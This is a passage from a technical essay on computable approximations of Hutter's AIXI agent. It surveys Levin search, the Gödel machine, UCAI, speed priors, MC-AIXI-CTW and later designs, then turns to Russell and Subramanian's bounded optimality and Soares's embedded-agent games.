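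Hutter does give some reasons for hope. If $M$ has to solve the same problem for many inputs, it can save the state of its proof search, so $c_p$ adds to the running time only once. Researchers have used Levin search on difficult learning problems despite its large factor, and a better theorem prover might find proofs much sooner than blind search. Hutter also speculates that special proof formats with much faster checking could shrink the constants to their logarithms. This seems too optimistic, because checking contributes only the factor $\ell(\text{proof})^2$ to $c_p$, while the exponential factor comes from the number of candidate proofs.

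In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter cites $M$ as a way to overcome the factor $2^l$ in AIXItl, though with an even larger additive constant. But when $M$ is applied to AIXItl as it stands, the theorem guarantees only a running time of about five times that of the fastest program that provably takes the same actions, plus the other two terms. Nobody has shown that such a program is much faster than AIXItl. If all such programs need close to $2^l\cdot t$ steps, $M$ cannot remove the factor $2^l$.

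The formal system used by $M$ can't prove that $M$ is correct, an observation Hutter credits to Peter van Emde Boas. $M$ relies on every proof it finds, so a proof that $M$ always gives the right answer would imply that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. People can still see why $M$ works by reasoning from outside the system.

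### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber objects to Levin search, $M$ and AIXItl because all three have a fixed search procedure that they can't improve. They will therefore always suffer slowdowns, which he puts at typically far more than $10^{1000}$. The factor $2^l$ reaches $10^{1000}$ when $l$ is about 3,300 bits, or some 400 characters of text. He thinks a sensible measure of success should count the time these slowdowns add.

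He imagines an environment in which the best action is always to press a lever that gives a reward each time. AIXItl would earn nothing until it finished its setup, which would take 400 million years in the example with $l_P = 100$. Hutter's measure doesn't count this delay because the first cycle starts after the setup. If rewards depend on real time, the agent should interrupt its setup and start pressing.

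His alternative, the Gödel machine, is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which could be any learning algorithm or even AIXItl, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected reward over the rest of its lifetime. That lifetime is measured in computation steps, so searching for proofs uses up part of it.

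The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs, dividing its time among them much as Levin search does. These programs can add only axioms and formulas that follow from earlier ones, so they can't produce an invalid proof.
2. One of these programs may propose a rewrite, which is a piece of code that changes the machine's software.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that carrying out the rewrite at a specified time has higher utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.
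4. If it finds such a proof and the specified time hasn't passed, the machine carries out the rewrite.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", in the sense that the machine couldn't expect to do better by waiting for another one. The proof works because the utility of leaving the software alone already includes the prospect that the unchanged machine would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later.

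For example, suppose a rewrite would bring an expected reward of 100. If the machine waited, it would find one worth 120 but lose 10 in the meantime, so waiting is worth 110. As long as its axioms are sound, the machine cannot prove that it should make the first rewrite, so it keeps searching. If it would lose 30 by waiting, then waiting is worth only 90, and the first rewrite is better.

This kind of optimality depends on the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they wrongly state that pressing a lever gives a reward, the machine may prove that it should spend its lifetime pressing the lever. A different proof searcher would also change the value of waiting, and so which rewrites count as optimal.

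The theorem covers only the rewrites the machine carries out, and it may never carry out any. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and that in some environments it can never prove any. In those environments, it keeps its initial problem solver permanently, however bad that solver is.

Even when a suitable proof exists, the machine has to find it with its initial searcher, which has the same kind of constant that Schmidhuber criticises in Hutter's algorithms. If the searcher gives $2^{-100}$ of its time to a program that generates the proof, finding the proof may take about $2^{100}$ times as long as running that program alone. The searcher might be much faster after a first useful rewrite, but the machine's lifetime could end before then. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems to supply as extra axioms to keep this initial delay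 small.

Gödel's result may also be a problem for rewrites that install a new proof searcher, which are useful only if the new searcher's proofs are reliable. If the new searcher uses the same axioms, the old one may have to prove that those axioms are trustworthy, which can't be done from the axioms alone. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes from outside the system that the axioms are consistent and doesn't show how the machine would overcome this problem.

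Schmidhuber responds to worries about unprovable improvements by saying that people can't do much better when no proof exists. But people often adopt a method because it has worked, without proof that it will keep working. His earlier success-story algorithm did something similar. It let a learner modify itself, measured the rewards that followed, and undid changes that didn't lead to a lasting increase in reward. He regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, but learners using the earlier algorithm had already solved a complex task in a partly hidden environment.

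## Compare other ways of bounding a universal agent

Hutter makes AIXItl computable by limiting the policies it can follow, but other approaches put the limit elsewhere. Katayama restricts the language that describes the environments. Schmidhuber's speed prior gives slow environments less weight, and an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW considers only environments with a short memory. Of these, only MC-AIXI-CTW requires little enough computation to run in practice.

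### A language whose programs always halt

Katayama's agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), follows AIXI's rule, but its environment programs come from a language in which every program halts, such as a typed lambda calculus. Such a language lets a program repeat a step only if the repetition is sure to end.

This removes AIXI's main obstacle. In the earlier example, AIXI couldn't determine whether a 4-bit program that had been running for a year would ever print the history. In Katayama's language the program must finish, so UCAI can wait for it. There are still infinitely many programs to consider, but their weights add up to at most 1, so the agent can calculate how much the unexamined ones could contribute. Suppose the programs it has examined make going left worth 5/32 and going right worth 4/32, and no reward exceeds 4. Once the unexamined programs weigh less than 1/128 in total, they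 can't close the gap of 1/32, and the agent can safely go left.

Katayama's first theorem is that UCAI can compute the value of every action to any precision. He uses exact real arithmetic, which represents a number as an endless stream of digits and calculates more of them on demand. Ordinary binary digits don't work well for this. For example, 0.010101… (a third) plus 0.001010… (a sixth) is one half, but no finite number of their digits shows whether the first digit of the sum should be 0 or 1. Katayama therefore also allows the digit −1, so the machine can write 1 immediately and correct it downwards later if necessary.

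Ties between actions are still a problem, as they are for AIXI. Katayama removes them by changing the prior slightly. He multiplies each program's weight by $1-\delta d$, where $d$ is a random number between 0 and 1 with infinitely many digits, and suggests $2^{-64}$ for $\delta$. His second theorem is that UCAI can then choose its action exactly, with probability 1. The theorem assumes a perfect source of random bits. It also assumes that the language has an if-then construct, because if every environment in the language treated left and right alike, no change to the weights could separate them.

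Neither theorem limits the computing time. If two actions had equal values before the random change, their values still agree to about 64 binary digits after it. To separate them, the agent has to consider programs with weights as small as $2^{-64}$, and there can be around $10^{19}$ of those. A single program can also take far too long, because languages of this kind allow repeated exponentiation. A short program can count to $2^{65536}$, a number with 19,729 digits, before it returns a percept. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, objects that UCAI has the same computing time problem as AIXItl, because cutting off its list of programs at $x$ bits still leaves a factor of $2^x$. That factor doesn't include the time each program takes.

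Katayama says that when UCAI reaches a deadline, it can use the digits it has and choose at random among the actions that are still tied. He thinks this makes UCAI stronger than AIXItl even under a deadline, because UCAI doesn't stop each program separately and can skip long programs once short ones have settled the choice. But without separate timeouts, one slow program near the start of the list can use up all the time. The agent may then reach its deadline with no digits and choose at random among all its actions.

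### Is UCAI more powerful than AIXItl?

The title of Katayama's paper says that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl. His reasons are that his language can imitate a Turing machine with any timeout and that UCAI has no limit on program length. Both reasons are sound if UCAI is compared with the agent that has the time-limited prior, which is what he takes AIXItl to be. UCAI gives weight to every environment that this agent considers, for any $t$ and $l$, and to many more.

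Hutter's actual AIXItl measures policies by their value under $\xi$, which includes all computable environments, and some of these have no program in Katayama's language. A language in which every program halts can't contain an interpreter for itself, because a program could then run the interpreter on itself and return a different output. UCAI has to run every program in the language, so an environment that runs a copy of UCAI is not among its hypotheses.

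Katayama argues that little is lost by requiring a world to finish its response within each cycle, because such a world can still contain a computer that runs forever, as long as that computer advances by a finite number of steps per cycle. This is a reasonable view of physical environments and a reason to prefer UCAI's prior, but it doesn't show that UCAI would collect more reward.

UCAI's one clear advantage is that it maximises value under its own prior, while AIXItl at fixed bounds only follows the highest value claim that has a short enough proof. UCAI can use an excellent policy of more than $l$ bits, which AIXItl cannot. So the title is right about the time-limited prior but unproved for AIXItl. Neither agent has a guarantee against rivals that use as much computing time as it does.

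### Priors that penalise slow environments

The universal prior ignores running time. In 2002, Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior that depends on both program length and running time. It uses a procedure much like Levin search, which in phase $i$ runs every program $q$ of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(q)}$ steps. A sequence gets more weight the earlier a program prints it.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote this prior, which they call $S_{\text{Fast}}$, in a simpler form and introduced a variant, $S_{Kt}$. Up to a constant factor in the first case, the weights of a bit sequence $x$ are

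$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\;\approx\;\sum_{q\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(q)}}{t(q,x)}\qquad\qquad S_{Kt}(x)\;=\;\sum_{q\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(q)}}{t(q,x)}$$

Each sum runs over the programs $q$ that print $x$, and $t(q,x)$ is the number of steps $q$ takes to print it. Under $S_{Kt}$, adding one bit to a program reduces its contribution to the sum as much as doubling its running time does. Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, an extra bit reduces it as much as quadrupling the running time.

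Suppose that, of the two programs for the digits of $\pi$ in the earlier example, the slow 100-bit one needs $2^n$ steps for the first $n$ digits and the fast 300-bit one needs $n^2$. At first the slow program has far more weight under $S_{Kt}$, because it is 200 bits shorter. From the 216th digit onwards the fast program has more, and the slow one's weight soon becomes negligible by comparison. Filan and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They also prove that all the sequences that take more than $t$ steps to compute share at most $1/t$ of the weight.

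The user of a speed prior therefore doesn't have to choose a cutoff in advance. Filan and colleagues contrast this with Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method, which is fast but requires the user to set a maximum running time beforehand and fails on anything slower.

Their main results concern sources that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of bits, $n$. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions, and the extra loss is how much more a predictor loses than one that knows the source.

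| | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic source | at most proportional to $\log n$ | at most proportional to $\log n$ |
| Extra loss on a random source | at most proportional to $\sqrt{n\log n}$ | no useful bound proved |
| Time to approximate the prior, any sequence | doubly exponential | exponential |
| Time to approximate the prior, sequence from a polynomial-time program | exponential | polynomial |

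The missing bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ matters because most real data are noisy. A program that prints $n$ tosses of a fair coin must be about $n$ bits long. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalizes each of these bits twice, so the proof method that works for $S_{Kt}$ gives only a bound proportional to $n$, which any predictor would satisfy.

$S_{Kt}$ has a better guarantee than $S_{\text{Fast}}$ but takes much longer to compute. After $k$ phases of the search, the programs that haven't finished can add at most $2^{-k}$ to $S_{\text{Fast}}$, but they may add nearly $2/k$ to $S_{Kt}$. A typical 10-bit sequence has a weight of about $2^{-10}$ or less, so the algorithm for $S_{Kt}$ has to run for more than 2,000 phases, or over $2^{2000}$ steps. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, a typical sequence of $n$ bits takes about $2n$ phases. A 50-bit sequence therefore takes $2.5\times10^{32}$ steps, or 8 million years on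 the machine assumed for AIXItl.

No algorithm can reduce either running time to polynomial for every sequence. Filan and colleagues show this by using the diagonal argument again. If a polynomial-time algorithm could closely approximate the prior, then a sequence that always takes the bit to which the approximation assigns lower probability would also be computable in polynomial time. The predictor would be wrong on every bit of a sequence that it should learn with only a few errors.

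These theorems are about prediction. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* states that the speed prior can scale the universal approach to agents down to a computable form. That is plausible for an agent with a finite horizon and a margin of error, since it can approximate the weights of the finitely many histories ahead of it. The agent would still have to search through every continuation up to the horizon. A bound on prediction errors also doesn't guarantee reward, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses.

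A speed prior also penalises only the environment's computing time. An agent that uses one assumes that the world is quick to compute, but the prior doesn't penalise the time the agent itself takes to choose an action.

### An agent that runs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built an agent that could play simple games on a workstation. They split AIXI's rule into learning, which assigns probabilities to future percepts, and planning, which finds the best action given those probabilities. They then replaced each part with a method that needs much less computation.

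For learning, they used context-tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression. The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each bit of the next percept from the bits just before it, called the context. To estimate a probability within one context, it counts the zeros and ones that have followed that context so far. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

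$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The agent doesn't know how long the context should be. It might need only the last bit or it might need the last ten, and the number may depend on what those bits are. A tree can describe each possible rule, with a branch wherever one more bit of context matters. CTW averages over all such trees up to a maximum depth $D$ and gives small trees more weight, much as the universal prior favours short programs.

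There are far too many trees to evaluate separately, but they share their parts. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), which presents an earlier version of the agent, gives the rule for combining them. Let $K_c$ be the probability that the counting formula assigns to all the bits seen after context $c$. The weighted probability $P_c$ is

$$P_c=\tfrac12 K_c+\tfrac12 P_{0c}\,P_{1c}$$

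where $0c$ and $1c$ are the two contexts that reach one bit further back. At the maximum depth, $P_c$ is simply $K_c$. The first term assumes that older bits make no difference, and the second assumes that they do. Updating the average after a new bit takes a number of steps proportional to $D$, whereas evaluating every tree would take about $2^{2^D}$.

For example, let $D$ be 1 and suppose the agent has predicted eight bits of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A 1 has followed 0 four times and a 0 has followed 1 four times. If the previous bit makes no difference, the agent has simply seen four zeros and four ones, and the formula gives those eight bits a probability of about 0.001. If the previous bit does matter, the probability is about 0.075, 70 times as high. The agent therefore relies almost entirely on the rule that uses the previous bit, and after the next 0 it predicts a 1 with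 a probability of 0.89.

AIXI plans by evaluating every possible continuation up to its horizon. In noughts and crosses, the agent has 9 possible actions and 19,683 possible observations per cycle, so nine cycles have about $10^{47}$ continuations. MC-AIXI-CTW samples a few thousand of them instead. For each sample, it simulates an action, draws a percept from the probabilities it has learned, and repeats these two steps until it reaches the horizon. It records the average reward after each action in a growing tree.

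To decide which action $a$ to try next from an imagined history $h$, it chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward found so far, $T$ counts visits, $m$ is the number of cycles left to the horizon, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards in a cycle. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second favours actions the agent has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ sets its weight. The agent can stop searching at any moment and take the best action found so far. As the number of simulations grows, its estimates converge to the values a full search would give.

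### Games and scores

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In the cheese maze, a mouse sees only the walls around it. In Extended Tiger, the agent must find which of two doors hides gold and which hides a tiger. Listening for the tiger lowers its score by 1 and helps only while the agent is sitting, but it must stand up before it opens a door. Kuhn poker is played with three cards. The table gives five of the results, and the last column shows the score when a simpler planner, which builds no tree, replaced the search.

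| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle | Reward with the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some of these scores are the highest possible. In Kuhn poker, the opponent plays an optimal strategy, and no player in the agent's position can average more than 1/18, or about 0.06, against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best policy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. A quarter of all cycles are then certain wins and the rest average zero, so the maximum average score is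 0.25. To reach it, the agent has to risk losing to rock, because that loss makes the opponent's next move predictable.

Planning made the largest difference in Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner scored about what an agent would get by listening for ever. In most of the other games, the two planners scored almost the same. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest test problems, where an accurate model matters more than a long plan. Their agent also matched or beat two earlier learning programs on the eight problems where they compared them, although one of the two was too slow to run on noughts and crosses.

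The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when it had the power to eat them. One cycle of this game takes 26 bits to record and the agent's context was 96 bits, so its predictions depended on less than four cycles of history.

MC-AIXI-CTW accepts that short memory in exchange for speed. Its guarantees cover environments in which the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, by rules that never change. In such an environment, its value estimates for any fixed policy converge to the true values. Veness and colleagues argue that if every mistake is also recoverable, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible, though they concede the argument isn't completely rigorous. The agent has no such guarantee in an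 environment that rewards it for naming the next digit of $\pi$, because as far as anyone knows, the last few digits don't help predict the next one. AIXI would give that environment a large weight because its program is short.

With more simulations and a deeper tree, MC-AIXI-CTW approaches the best agent for worlds with finite memory. Unlike AIXItl, it doesn't approach AIXI.

The approximation also loses AIXI's way of exploring, which requires the agent to plan far enough ahead to benefit from the information it gathers. MC-AIXI-CTW planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so Veness and colleagues had it take random actions while it was learning.

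### Experiments and theorems

Scores on these games can't confirm or refute Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, because the theorem has a proof and MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't contain a search for proofs or a list of policies with claims. The games also can't measure how close the agent comes to AIXI. AIXI's advantage is an average over all computable environments, and a few chosen games are a tiny part of it. Nobody can calculate AIXI's own score in the games, and *From AGI to ASI* points out that the measure of intelligence based on that average is also uncomputable.

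The experiments provide evidence on whether AIXI's general approach still works after drastic simplification, which the theorems don't address. An agent that averages over many models, prefers simple ones and plans with the result learned several games without being told the rules. It needed a lot of data, though, including five million cycles for a game with three cards.

### Later approximations

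Researchers then enlarged the set of environments. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) traces this work to Φ-AIXI-CTW, a 2022 agent that it calls the best approximation of AIXI at the time. Φ-AIXI-CTW replaces the most recent bits with features of the history expressed in logic, so an event from long ago can affect a prediction. It chooses its features once, at the start, but the method in the 2023 paper lets the agent receive new ones while running. AIXIjs, the online introduction mentioned earlier, uses small sets of environments for teaching, and readers can watch its agents explore grid worlds in a web browser.

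Some designs are meant to work without planning. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. It predicts its own later actions, uses that prediction to estimate the reward of each action it could take now, and takes the one with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, because we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow. Self-AIXI avoids the search that planning requires, but its mixture over environments is still uncomputable because of the halting problem.

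Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the result requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on the mixture of policies that must contain it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* adds that the agent must explore enough to learn about its world.

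*A Model-Free Universal AI* also drops the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, uses the rewards that followed its past actions to predict directly how much reward each available action will bring over the next $H$ cycles. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally takes a random one. AIQI simulates nothing, and each decision needs only one prediction per action.

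The paper proves that AIQI's value eventually stays within a margin ε of the best achievable value in its environment. Lattimore and Hutter had ruled this out for deterministic policies when ε is less than 1/4, but their result doesn't apply to AIQI because it takes random actions. The proof again needs a grain of truth, which the paper provides with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. AIQI in this form isn't computable, and the experiments use a computable approximation.

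Neural networks offer another way to avoid running every program for each prediction. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) generated training data by running random programs on a universal Turing machine, then trained networks to predict the output. The paper proves that in the limit this training leads to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. The networks improved with size, and large ones did well on prediction tasks they hadn't trained on. Large networks reached optimal performance on sources with a variable but limited memory, the kind that context trees describe.

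No actual network comes close to the limit in that theorem. Training data can come only from programs that someone has run for a finite time, and a trained network does a limited amount of computing per prediction. The diagonal argument therefore gives a computable sequence that the network predicts wrongly at every step. The experiments measure how well a network of a given size predicts the sequences tested, and they don't cover choosing actions.

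The table compares these designs with AIXItl. Where a design only predicts, the guarantee is about errors and not about reward.

| Design | Limit | Guarantee | Cost | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | policies of $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle, proofs of $l_P$ bits | its claim is at least as high as that of any rival within the limits | $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps of setup, then $2^l\cdot t$ per cycle | good policies without short proofs of high claims |
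| UCAI | environment language in which every program halts | exact choice of the best action under its own prior, with probability 1 | finite, with no bound | computable environments outside the language |
| Speed prior $S_{Kt}$ | less weight for slow programs | few errors on polynomial-time sources, including random ones | doubly exponential | slow environments; no theorem about actions |
| Speed prior $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | less weight for slow programs | few errors on deterministic polynomial-time sources | exponential | as for $S_{Kt}$, and no useful bound for random sources |
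| MC-AIXI-CTW | environments with a short memory, sampled plans | accurate values in unchanging environments of that kind | 0.1 to 13 seconds per action in the test games | universality, and AIXI's way of exploring |
| Self-AIXI and AIQI | no search through future actions | approach to optimal value, given a grain of truth | uncomputable in their exact form | a guarantee for any version that can run |
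| Networks trained on random programs | size of the network and its training data | ideal prediction in the limit of training | training once, then a fixed amount per prediction | any guarantee for a finite network; no theorem about actions |

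## Count the agent's own computing time against it

AIXItl can spend $2^l\cdot t$ steps on every action because its environment waits for each action. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that take turns writing on the tapes that connect them. Nothing in the model measures how long a turn lasts, so the agent receives the same percept whether it acts after a microsecond or a billion years.

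The agent's thinking also has no side effects in this model. Each machine has work tapes that the other can't read, so the environment receives the agent's actions but not the calculations behind them. Neither assumption holds for a physical computer, which takes time to compute, gives off heat and has a case that somebody could open.

### An offer that lapses

Suppose a computer receives an offer worth 10 that lapses after 1,000 computation steps. One program needs 800 steps to work out how to accept the offer, so it collects the 10. Suppose also, rather unrealistically, that this program is only 20 bits long and has the highest claimed value on AIXItl's list. With $l=20$ and $t=800$, AIXItl runs about $2^{20}$ programs for up to 800 steps each before it acts, which takes about $8.4\times10^8$ steps. The offer lapses when AIXItl has done about a millionth of this work.

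In Hutter's model the offer would still be there, and AIXItl would get the 10. His theorem is true whether or not the offer expires, because it compares claims and does not involve elapsed time.

Smaller bounds don't help, because in 1,000 steps AIXItl can give 800 steps to only one program. If it divides the time among 32 programs, each gets 31 steps and the useful one doesn't finish. A computer about 840,000 times as fast would let AIXItl collect the offer, but any single program on that computer could use 840 million steps before the deadline.

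Making the cycles in Hutter's model very short and adding an action that means "nothing yet" would impose the deadline on AIXItl's rivals, but not on AIXItl's own computation. A program that thought for many cycles would lose the offer, as it should. But AIXItl would still take $2^l\cdot t$ steps within each short cycle while the environment waited.

Schmidhuber's example of the lever raises the same objection to AIXItl's long setup. The lapsing offer extends the objection to every cycle, so it applies even if somebody has completed the setup in advance. Wang's definition of intelligence also requires real-time operation.

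### The best program for a given machine

Five years before Hutter introduced AIXI, Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard that counts computing time in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. In their model, the environment moves forward at every clock tick. The computer carries out a fixed number of instructions per tick, and if the program hasn't reached a decision, the agent does nothing or repeats its last action.

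Let $C$ be a computer and $L_C$ the set of all programs it can run. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest expected utility of any program in this set:

$$p_{\text{opt}}\;=\;\arg\max_{p\,\in\,L_C}\;\sum_{q}\Pr(q)\;U(p,C,q)$$

Here $\Pr(q)$ is the probability of environment $q$, and $U(p,C,q)$ is the utility of everything that happens when $C$ runs $p$ in $q$. The formula doesn't need a separate penalty for slow programs, because missing a deadline leads to a worse history. It also ranks programs by their results, whereas AIXItl ranks them by their own value estimates.

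Russell and Subramanian distinguish this standard from three older ones. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, as if thinking took no time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. Their example is a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. It loses under tournament time limits because its search doesn't take them into account.

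Metalevel rationality is an attempt to fix this. For each decision, the agent chooses the best combination of a calculation and an action, so it thinks longer only when that is worth the delay. But choosing what to calculate is itself a calculation, and often harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by comparing whole programs in advance. A program can waste effort on some decisions and still be optimal, as long as no other program does better overall.

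| Standard | Requirement | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | the best action at every instant | no; AIXI meets it under $\xi$, but only if its actions arrive without being computed |
| Calculative rationality | the action that was best at the start, however late | only approximately, and with large enough bounds |
| Metalevel rationality | the best combination of calculation and action for each decision | no; it runs its whole list whether or not the answer is worth the wait |
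| Bounded optimality | the best program the computer can run | no, if the environment contains the lapsing offer |

The second row relies on the convergence result for finite lifetimes. The last row shows a definite failure, since the 800-step program runs on the same computer as AIXItl and earns 10, while AIXItl earns nothing.

### Sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian build bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of agent. The agent has a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality, which is the expected reward for acting on its output. It runs some of them one after another. At the deadline, it acts on the output of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

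If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. For the lapsing offer, if only the 800-step program and slower ones can collect the 10, the computer should run only the 800-step program.

When the deadline is unknown, the most accurate procedure can be a worse choice than a quicker, less accurate one. One of their examples has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a fixed deadline of 10 seconds, the third is best. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, the third has only a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, so running it alone gives an expected quality of $0.3\times0.7=0.21$. The second has a 0.5 chance of finishing in time, which gives 0.25. Running the first and then the second also gives 0.25, and no other order does better.

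As a practical example, Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Letters arrived at random intervals, and the machine had 40 neural networks to choose from, of which the slower ones were more accurate. Running a well-chosen sequence of networks, quick ones first, gave about 7 per cent more utility than the best single network at the best sorting speed, with no additional hardware. The simulation is small and its accuracy curve is an assumption, but unlike Hutter's theorem, it compares programs on the same machine with the same time available.

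### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is a demanding standard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program may use a computer that is faster by some fixed factor $k$, and has to match the others only in sufficiently complex environments. If $V^*(p,C,n)$ is the worst result of program $p$ on computer $C$ in any environment of complexity $n$, then $p$ meets the standard if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that

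$$V^{*}(p,\,kC,\,n)\;\ge\;V^{*}(p',\,C,\,n)\qquad\text{for every program } p' \text{ and every } n>n_0$$

where $kC$ is a computer $k$ times as fast as $C$.

This makes it possible to build one program for all deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. On a computer four times as fast, the program has the third procedure's answer after 2.75 seconds in the three-procedure example. The best sequence on the original computer has only the second procedure's answer, and that takes 7 seconds. Russell and Subramanian prove that a computer four times as fast is enough whenever the program has an exactly optimal procedure for each deadline. The agent also needs a signal when the deadline arrives, or some other way of knowing when to stop.

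Levin search uses the same doubling trick, which multiplies its running time by the same factor of 4, but it also takes $2^{\ell(p)}$ times longer because it has to find the right program. Here the designer supplies the right procedure for each deadline, so there is no second factor.

AIXItl does have to search. For the lapsing offer, its factor $k$ is about 840,000 when $l$ is 20, and it doubles with each further bit, so at $l=100$ it would be around $10^{30}$. Russell and Subramanian would be happy with a fixed factor "unless $k$ were enormous", which this surely is. Hutter's theorem also doesn't show that AIXItl would meet the definition on a computer that fast. It guarantees only that AIXItl makes a higher claim than rivals of up to $l$ bits. The definition covers every program that the original computer can run.

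Russell and Subramanian considered slowing the environment by a factor of $k$ instead of speeding up the computer, but rejected this as less realistic. Hutter's model goes further, since the environment slows down by whatever factor the agent needs.

### Finding the best program

A bounded-optimal program always exists if the computer has finite memory, because there are only finitely many programs to compare, but finding it is hard. Russell and Subramanian consider chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is $2^{26}$ bits, so the memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. One of these programs has the best expected tournament score, but Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

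Russell and Subramanian do have efficient methods for a fixed list of procedures. If the designer has to learn the procedures from sample episodes, another of their theorems shows that, with high probability, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon+2\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall of the learned procedures and $\varepsilon'$ is the error in estimating their quality. But these agents are very simple, and the learning takes place outside them. They leave open what happens when the agent itself must learn while it runs.

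So bounded optimality also leaves out some computing, namely the designer's search for the program, much as Hutter's analysis leaves out AIXItl's setup. The difference is that bounded optimality counts every step the agent takes after it starts, while the world keeps changing.

The best program also depends on the class of environments and on the computer. If "yes" is always the right answer to the lapsing offer, the best program says "yes" at once. If "yes" sometimes loses the agent 50, the 800-step calculation may be worth doing. In the example with three procedures and a random deadline, doubling the computer's speed makes the third procedure worth 0.455 and the second 0.375, which reverses their order.

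*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) combines bounded optimality with a universal prior, which removes the need to choose a narrow class of environments. The agent has a fixed number of steps per cycle and a fixed amount of memory, and it may rewrite its own program within these limits. Unlike Hutter's $l$, the memory limit covers working storage as well as code. The best such agent is a computable program on a finite list, but Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the definition that picks it out is uncomputable, so the definition gives no procedure for finding it. The choice of universal computer matters again, for the reasons Leike and Hutter gave.

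### When others can observe the agent's thinking

Hutter assumes that the environment waits while the agent computes and that the agent's calculations stay private. Deadlines violate the first assumption. In 2014, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised two games that violate the second.

The first is a trade between two robots. Rob runs AIXItl and carries goods worth 1, while Omega carries goods worth 100. Omega will trade only if it inspects Rob's memory and finds, in the first eight registers, a short, easily checked program that drops Rob's goods in the next step and then waits. AIXItl controls only its output, and those registers contain its own program, which it cannot replace. So it fails the inspection every time, however large its bounds are and however often the game is repeated. AIXI would fail for the same reason, even in a world where a machine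 could run it. A short program written for the game can complete the trade.

The second game is less contrived. If Rob and Omega both cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can instead exploit Omega's cooperation and get 3 while Omega gets nothing, but working out how takes enough computing to heat Rob's hardware. Omega measures the temperature and defects if Rob is hot, which leaves both with 1. A program that cooperates without much computing gets 2. AIXItl runs every program on its list in every cycle, whatever it decides, so it is always hot and gets 1.

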